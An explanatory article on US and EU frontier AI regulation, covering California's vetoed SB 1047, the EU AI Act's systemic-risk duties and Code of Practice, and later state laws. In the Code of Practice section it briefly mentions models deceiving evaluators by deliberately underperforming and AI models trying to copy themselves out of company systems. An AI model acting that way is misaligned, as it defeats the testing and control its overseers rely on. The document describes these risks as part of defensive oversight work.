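# US and European regulation of frontier AI after California's SB 1047

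## SB 1047 and the law at the time of the veto

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024 California came close to enacting the first American law of this kind. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The European Union had just enacted duties of its own, and American states and members of Congress have since tried several other designs. Lawmakers have continued to reuse some parts of SB 1047 and avoid others.

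### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day. A single general model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs. Thousands of companies may build products on it, so a dangerous ability in the model can appear in all of those products. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing a later California bill, gave the usual reason for singling out such models: one of them "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic". Singling them out is also practical, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and a law confined to those companies leaves startups and universities alone.

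Legislators need a test for which models a law covers, and nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Most laws therefore rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train the model. A developer can estimate this in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. Compute is only a proxy for capability. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, but better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a fixed threshold does not account for that.

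SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. The smallest cluster that met the bill's definition of a large computing cluster could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, so at full capacity it would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

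The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

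Several accounts misstate these thresholds. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM, joins the two main conditions with "or", which would have made the bill much broader. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, put the fine-tuning threshold at $100 million and 10^25 operations. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* correctly gives $10 million but omits the number of operations.

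From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the bill's computing-operation thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. A model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it turned out to be, and Newsom gave this as one reason for his veto.

The developer's central duty was to take reasonable care against "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of four things:

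- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- harm on that same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime if a person had done it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

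### What a developer had to do

Some duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The framework had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how those tests dealt with later modifications, and when the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the state attorney general the full version on request, and review the framework every year.

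The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning that it could promptly halt training and shut down every copy of the model under its control. Critics often called this a kill switch. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed this out to reassure developers who work with open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

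The developer had more duties before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training and testing. It had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not go ahead, even with use inside the company. The developer made this judgement itself and did not need an official's approval to release the model, but the attorney general could sue if it judged badly.

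"Reasonable care" is an old idea in tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. It means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argued that AI developers already owe this duty under common law, and that SB 1047 mostly clarified the steps needed to meet it. The bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's framework, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive, so a developer that fully followed a mediocre framework could still have lost in court.

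Several provisions of the bill were meant to let outsiders check developers' claims. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly compliance statement that assessed the risk that the safety framework might not be enough. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included theft of a model's parameters, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

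SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to train one. Operators would have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the computing resources that the customer was using.

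### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's enforcement section. The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its framework therefore risked a court order and the state's legal costs, but no fine. The attorney general could also seek damages, and ask a court for an injunction before anyone was harmed.

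The whistleblower rules applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Employees, contractors and even unpaid advisers could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was below the bill's thresholds or the employer had broken no law. The bill also required developers to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and to send monthly updates to the person who complained.

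### What the legislature took out

Earlier drafts were tougher in several respects. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes that Wiener accepted two weeks before passage. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, so his account is favourable, but it agrees with the final text on the main points.

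| Matter | Before the August amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve its rules |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or imminent risk |
| False certification | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
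| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and more than $10 million |
| Safety framework | Filed with the Division | Published with redactions |
| Prices | Uniform public price schedules | No rule |

Some changes weakened the bill, but others strengthened it. The final text added a requirement to publish the safety framework. It also required yearly audits starting in 2026, whereas the June version would have required certificates from accredited auditors only from 2028.

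Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had asked for many of these changes and judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It still worried about audits, because auditors had to check compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care. It feared that the ambiguous wording could lead to needless enforcement before any harm had occurred, or that badly run audits would distract from the bill's main safety aims. It had a similar worry about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions.

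### The votes and the two camps

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Same-day press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give counts of 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, which differ slightly from the final record. Overriding Newsom's veto would have required two thirds of both houses. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of that in an 80-seat chamber, and CFO Dive reported that overrides are rare in California.

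Supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field. They argued that developers are in the best position to prevent critical harms and so should be held accountable for them. The bill's sponsors, which included Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, presented it as a light-touch measure, much of which wrote into law what the leading companies had already promised to do. Anthropic's support was more qualified than its frequent appearance on lists of endorsers suggests. It wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. It most liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety framework and be honest with the public about it.

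Opponents objected to the bill for different reasons. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, while Meta said the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Google also opposed it, as did the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, partly because it regulated the development of models instead of their harmful uses. In its letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work.

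Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley feared that researchers would lose access to advanced open models. The August amendments only partly addressed this concern. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, but the original developer still had to consider what others might do to its model, including removing the safeguards. Accounting for that is much harder once anyone can download the model.

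The most detailed case against the amended bill came from two Democratic members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024). They argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the law were badly underdeveloped, so the state would be enforcing tests nobody yet knew how to write. They also doubted that the law would work, because a developer in another state could release an open model that Californians could download. They preferred to limit weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting, which drew much less criticism than its liability rules.

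### The veto message

Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on the system's actual risks. Such a bill could leave people with "a false sense of security", he argued, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He gave no example of such a model, but he was right that the bill's text would not have covered them. Evidence from the two years since bears on whether they have become dangerous enough to matter.

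He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model. It did not distinguish between a system used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and a system doing something trivial. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection describes the bill's coverage fairly but its burden less fairly, because the safety duties fell on the company that trained the model. A shop running a customer-service chatbot on a covered model would have had none of those duties.

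Newsom also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology and was based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not discuss the bill's yearly updates to the compute thresholds, which Wiener had included to address this kind of concern.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He rejected the argument that states should not regulate AI risks with national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He raised no specific objection to audits, shutdown capability or whistleblower protection. This left considerable room for another bill. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to develop a framework, according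 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

### The law elsewhere in September 2024

The EU's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, regardless of how much the training cost.

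At the federal level, President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Chun and colleagues count over 100 tasks in it for more than 50 federal bodies, on subjects from civil rights to the government's own use of AI. The important part for frontier developers was a requirement to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. In response to the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute to develop guidance and tests. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that guidance, and Newsom cited the same work as an example of the evidence-based approach he preferred. Because a president can rescind an executive order, these federal measures were not permanent, and Donald Trump rescinded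 the order in January 2025, less than four months after the veto.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so no federal statute could preempt, or displace, California's. Congress can preempt state law because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. It can do so with strong national rules, with weak ones, or by banning state action without setting national rules, and the choice matters a great deal to developers. A clause in SB 1047 made it yield to any federal law that preempted it. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption, but thought the state should leave regulation of frontier models to Congress.

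### Main events after the veto

- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2025:** Those duties begin to apply.
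- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, which reached the finish line before New York's, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, the state's own frontier law.
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulate a federal draft that would preempt state laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
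- **6 July 2026:** Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signs SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.
- **18 September 2026:** Newsom orders state agencies to speed up two new California laws on AI auditors and to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and kill switches, as Moses (2026) noted in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.
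- **16 November 2026:** The agencies' recommendations fall due.

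## The European case: duties owed to a public regulator

Supporters of the European approach hold that a developer should assess severe risks before its model reaches the market and that a public body should see the assessment. SB 1047 also called for an assessment before release, but it did not set up a specialist regulator to read it. In the EU, developers answer to the AI Office, a standing regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

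When enforcement started in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) justified the extra duties on the most advanced models by the large-scale harms they might cause, from biological incidents to AI acting outside human control. Supporters of these duties also think it unwise to wait for complete evidence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the voluntary document that fills in the Act's detail, invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot yet fully measure. It concludes that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption as well as what models can do today.

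Commission officials also make an economic argument. In autumn 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, responded to American opposition to international AI rules by arguing that well-designed regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Her claim is hard to test because trust in AI products depends on much besides the law.

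### Baseline duties and the four additions

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider of a general-purpose model has the baseline duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, whose text includes the 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

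A developer is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases a model under a free licence and publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the stricter rules by making a frontier model downloadable.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to begin above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The developer must:

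- evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
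- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The developer must also notify the Commission that it has such a model, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes. It does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but does not state how much risk may remain, and much of the later argument about the European system concerns that omission.

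The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Why a code carries the detail

The EU's legislators faced the same lack of mature tests that Lofgren and Eshoo had cited in opposing SB 1047. They put the duties in Article 55 and left the methods for later, so the article does not name any tests or set a level of security.

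The permanent solution is meant to be a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator initially assumes that the developer complies. Until a standard exists, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The EU AI Act's *Article 56* (2024) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate such codes. It lists what they should cover, including how to keep documentation up to date and how detailed the training summary should be. A code is easier to revise than a statute, which is useful when the best testing methods change from year to year.

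The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code and lead its four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides the systemic-risk work into risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired those three groups and wrote the Safety and Security chapter with their vice-chairs.

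Companies, civil society groups and academics commented on the drafts. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000, while Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Office consulted more than 1,400 industry stakeholders. The figures may count different groups.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three drafts of the code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of 10 July 2025. The final version came two months late, which Deloitte attributes to substantive disagreements between stakeholders. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The lower number does not in itself make the final text weaker, since one commitment can contain many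 measures. The third draft had no key performance indicators, which are numerical measures that outsiders might have used to score a developer, and its drafters warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead.

The drafters also disagreed about what "systemic risk" should cover. Some wanted it to mean extreme dangers to society, and others wanted equal attention to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise. Developers must consider several broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but the short list of risks that every developer must assess consists mostly of traditional AI safety concerns, such as weapons and loss of control. A developer therefore has to assess discrimination in depth only if its own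 review finds that the model poses a systemic risk of it.

In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They are hardly neutral judges, but they also warned that the chapter would succeed only if the Commission took several further steps, including hiring many more technical staff and updating the text regularly.

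### One model's path through the chapter

Suppose a company has signed the Code but has no safety framework yet. On 1 March it notifies the Commission that a new model falls into the systemic-risk category, and it plans to release the model in the EU on 1 June.

The company must first approve the framework, within four weeks of the notification (by 29 March) and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, what level of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that passes the highest danger level any of its models has reached so far. The company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

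During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time training compute reaches a certain amount. It should study any surprising results more closely. It must then complete a full assessment before releasing the model.

In the full assessment, the company first identifies the systemic risks. It considers the broad types of risk, what this model and similar ones can do, and past incidents. Whatever it finds, it must also examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur.

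It then analyses each risk, using outside information and tests of the model. The Code requires testers to match the skill and tools of the attackers in the scenarios, since a weak attempt to extract dangerous help proves little. They must also use methods that reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must normally take part.

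At the end of the analysis, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability or a rating such as "moderate".

Next the company decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the model with tiers defined in its own framework. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. One tier might cover models that help a novice produce a known pathogen, and a higher tier might cover models that help an expert design a new one. The company must leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed something, and users may get around the safeguards.

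The company may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. This rule covers continued development and use as well as release, so on paper it can stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, as SB 1047 would have done. The legal basis for this part of the Code is uncertain because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a model it never releases falls outside the Act.

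If the risks are too high, the company adds safeguards, restricts the release or delays it, and then repeats the assessment. Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards have to withstand people who try to defeat them.

The company must also protect the model from theft. It sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include hostile insiders and outside groups without state backing. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code describes an outside group with the strength of about ten experienced professionals, which spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation and starts with no access to the company. The Code does not list foreign intelligence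 services, but a developer must cover any other attackers it expects. Security measures include encrypting the model's parameters, keeping a register of every copy, and running background checks on staff who could access the parameters.

The security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, and they end once the developer publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them.

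The company then writes its model report, with its full case for release. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and how the company reached its decision. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that AI Office staff can judge the results for themselves. It also compares the model's risks with and without safeguards and describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

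The AI Office must receive the report by the time of release, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report could therefore arrive on the day of release, leaving the AI Office no time to study it before the public gets the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay that includes its reasons for going ahead. The Code therefore requires the developer to complete its assessment before release, but does not require the AI Office to have read it by then.

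After release, the company keeps monitoring the model, for example by collecting user feedback and watching for signs of misuse. It must give some independent researchers free access and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if the researchers follow certain rules. The company has to update its report if new evidence seriously undermines the case for release. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months even without such evidence. It must also finish a new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that affects the case for release, such as giving the model powerful new tools.

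The Code sets lighter requirements for models that are no more dangerous than an existing one. If a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and raises no new risk scenario, the developer can skip outside evaluations and publishing summaries. A flagship model that outscores all its predecessors will therefore not qualify. Models released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as reference models if the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks unacceptable.

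### What the AI Office receives and what the public can read

The regulator receives far more than the public does. For models with systemic risk whose developers follow the Code, the main documents divide between the two as follows.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content | Same version as the public | Published in full |
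| Safety framework | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | Summary, where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
| Model report | Unredacted, by the time of release | Summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Records of key risk decisions | On request | No duty to publish |

Samwald and colleagues require developers to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and developers may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A developer could argue that a given report needs no public summary. SB 1047's duty to publish a redacted framework had no such condition.

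European officials receive documents that Californian officials would have had to request. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers file, including trade secrets. Officials can therefore more easily demand an unredacted report, since a company can describe a weakness in its safeguards without revealing it to attackers. The same rules prevent journalists, researchers and rival companies from checking whether the AI Office has read a report carefully or accepted a poor argument.

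### Signatories, xAI and Meta

The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that may never build a model in the systemic-risk category. The chairs drafted the Safety and Security chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet its duties. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

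xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta had signed none of the Code by the time enforcement began, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Refusing to sign the code does not remove any of a developer's duties under the Act. Article 55 requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. If Meta's models fall into the systemic-risk category, the company must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems. It must also persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, a term the article does not define.

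Refusing to sign the Code changes what a developer must send the AI Office without being asked. Article 55 requires incident reports, but the duty to file a safety framework and a model report comes only from the Code. If a developer has not signed, the AI Office has to request the equivalent documents, and it may do so only after the model is released.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI, a signatory to the Code, had set out how its safety, security and transparency work followed it.

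### How much the wording settles

Critics complain that companies cannot tell what the rules require. The Code relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition gives developers little help in judging whether their safeguards are appropriate.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, traces the problem to the Act itself, arguing that it builds uncertainty about what advanced models might do into the law, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers too little guidance on turning its high-level requirements into effective risk management. The paper overstates the Code's strictness by listing quantitative risk indicators among the requirements, when the Code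 accepts a verbal rating. Developers therefore have even less guidance than the paper supposes, which strengthens its criticism.

Defenders reply that precise rules would soon be out of date. A law that named tests in 2024 would still require that year's methods, while a duty to use the state of the art becomes more demanding as methods improve. The Code also states that developers should interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which makes loopholes in its wording harder to exploit. Even with its open terms, the chapter is much more specific than the Act. In July 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

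Regulators and researchers can also supply detail later, and they have started to. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The study analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a checklist. The commitment was already among the more concrete ones. A company is presumed to meet the commitment's main requirement if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and at least one executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products.

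GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* also addresses the rule that developers describe how they intend a model to behave. It suggests comparing that description with the developer's advertising and planned tests to see whether it omits an important behaviour.

Where such guidance exists, it answers the objection. But the Commission's study came 15 months after the Code and covers one of ten commitments, and the hardest question, how safe is safe enough, is hard to reduce to a checklist.

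### A voluntary text with legal effects

The Code is voluntary, but it largely determines what complying with a binding law involves. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the policy choices in the Code, recounts how critics in Europe often dismissed early self-regulation as a poor substitute for hard law. Opinion changed as digital technology developed faster, and after EU consumer law gave industry codes the backing of a regulator.

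Some constitutional lawyers object more fundamentally. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* argues that the EU legislature may delegate only clearly defined powers and must decide central and controversial questions itself. It says rules on systemic risk break this principle because they leave companies and the Commission to interpret contested values and perhaps to restrict fundamental rights. The argument concerns EU risk regulation generally. It is weaker against a duty to keep a model from helping to build a nerve agent, since few people dispute that aim. It is stronger against rules on harmful manipulation, which require a developer to decide when persuasion becomes an abuse.

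Supporters answer that elected legislators did set the duties, in Article 55, and that the Code offers one way of meeting them, which developers need not choose. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, also had to confirm that the Code was adequate. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as its own text makes clear. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity only to developers who follow a harmonised standard, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* states that signatories who keep to the Code also enjoy it.

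This answer is good on the law but weaker in practice. The Commission advertises signing the Code as the route with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, thinks the AI Office's first requests show that it expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the AI Office is using the Code to judge even companies that declined to sign it. A developer with a different but equally good method could still persuade the AI Office that it complies with the law, but there is no published test for what it would have to show.

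### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the developer defines the tiers, chooses the safety margin, runs most of the tests and makes the final decision. It also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Under SB 1047, a court could at least have tested the developer's judgement against the standard of reasonable care.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions it has little power over. In her account, safety depends on technical findings and also on decisions about what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She writes that nobody holds developers accountable for these decisions or makes developers disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

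Her criticism is partly too strong for companies that signed the Code. The Code requires them to explain in a model report how they decided to proceed and to justify the risk they accepted. They must also keep a record of their key decisions for the AI Office. But the public sees only summaries. Each developer also writes its own risk tiers, so AI Office staff cannot tell which of two models is safer just by comparing their reports. A shared taxonomy would help with both problems.

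The chairs' reply to such worries depends on a capable regulator. A developer that has to defend its reasoning to experts, with test samples attached, has less room for convenient assumptions than one that writes only for itself. The AI Office can also run its own evaluations. All of this requires staff who can spot a weak argument in a long technical document. The chairs wanted 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit, and Soares reported in July 2026 that it had 38.

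Employees are another check on the developer's judgement, since they may know that a report leaves something out. The Code treats protection from retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, which is much weaker than the enforceable rights in SB 1047. The chairs thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office now has a confidential channel where people who work with developers can report possible violations without going through the company.

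## The American state case: publish a safety plan and keep to it

California and New York require less of their officials than the EU requires of the AI Office. Supporters of this approach argue that a government should not prescribe safety measures it cannot yet judge, but that it can make developers publish their own safety plans and penalise any developer that departs from its plan or misleads people about it. Outsiders such as researchers, journalists and customers then do much of the reading of these plans.

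This design answers Lofgren and Eshoo's objection that SB 1047 relied on tests nobody yet knew how to write. Under a publication law, the developer writes the tests, and the state only has to establish whether the developer did what it said it would. How much the public gains depends on what developers choose to write.

### The expert group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li and Chayes had worried publicly about SB 1047's effect on open research. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill and set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify".

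Newsom had asked for rules grounded in empirical analysis, and the group agreed that the science of testing AI was immature. But it counted simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence too, so it did not think lawmakers should wait for people to get hurt. It recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. The clearest example is a duty to disclose, which on this view is partly a way for the state to find out what else it should require.

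Bommasani and colleagues saw gaps in what the public knew about developers' data, security practices and tests before release. Developers know more about their own models than anyone else does. The group compared this with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis for legislators, uses the comparison to justify publishing risk assessments. Bommasani and colleagues thought developers could safely publish general facts about a risk, but should disclose a specific weakness to those who can fix it before telling everyone else.

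The group noticed that most whistleblower protections cover people who report that their employer has broken the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, so an employee who reports the breach might not be protected. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports.

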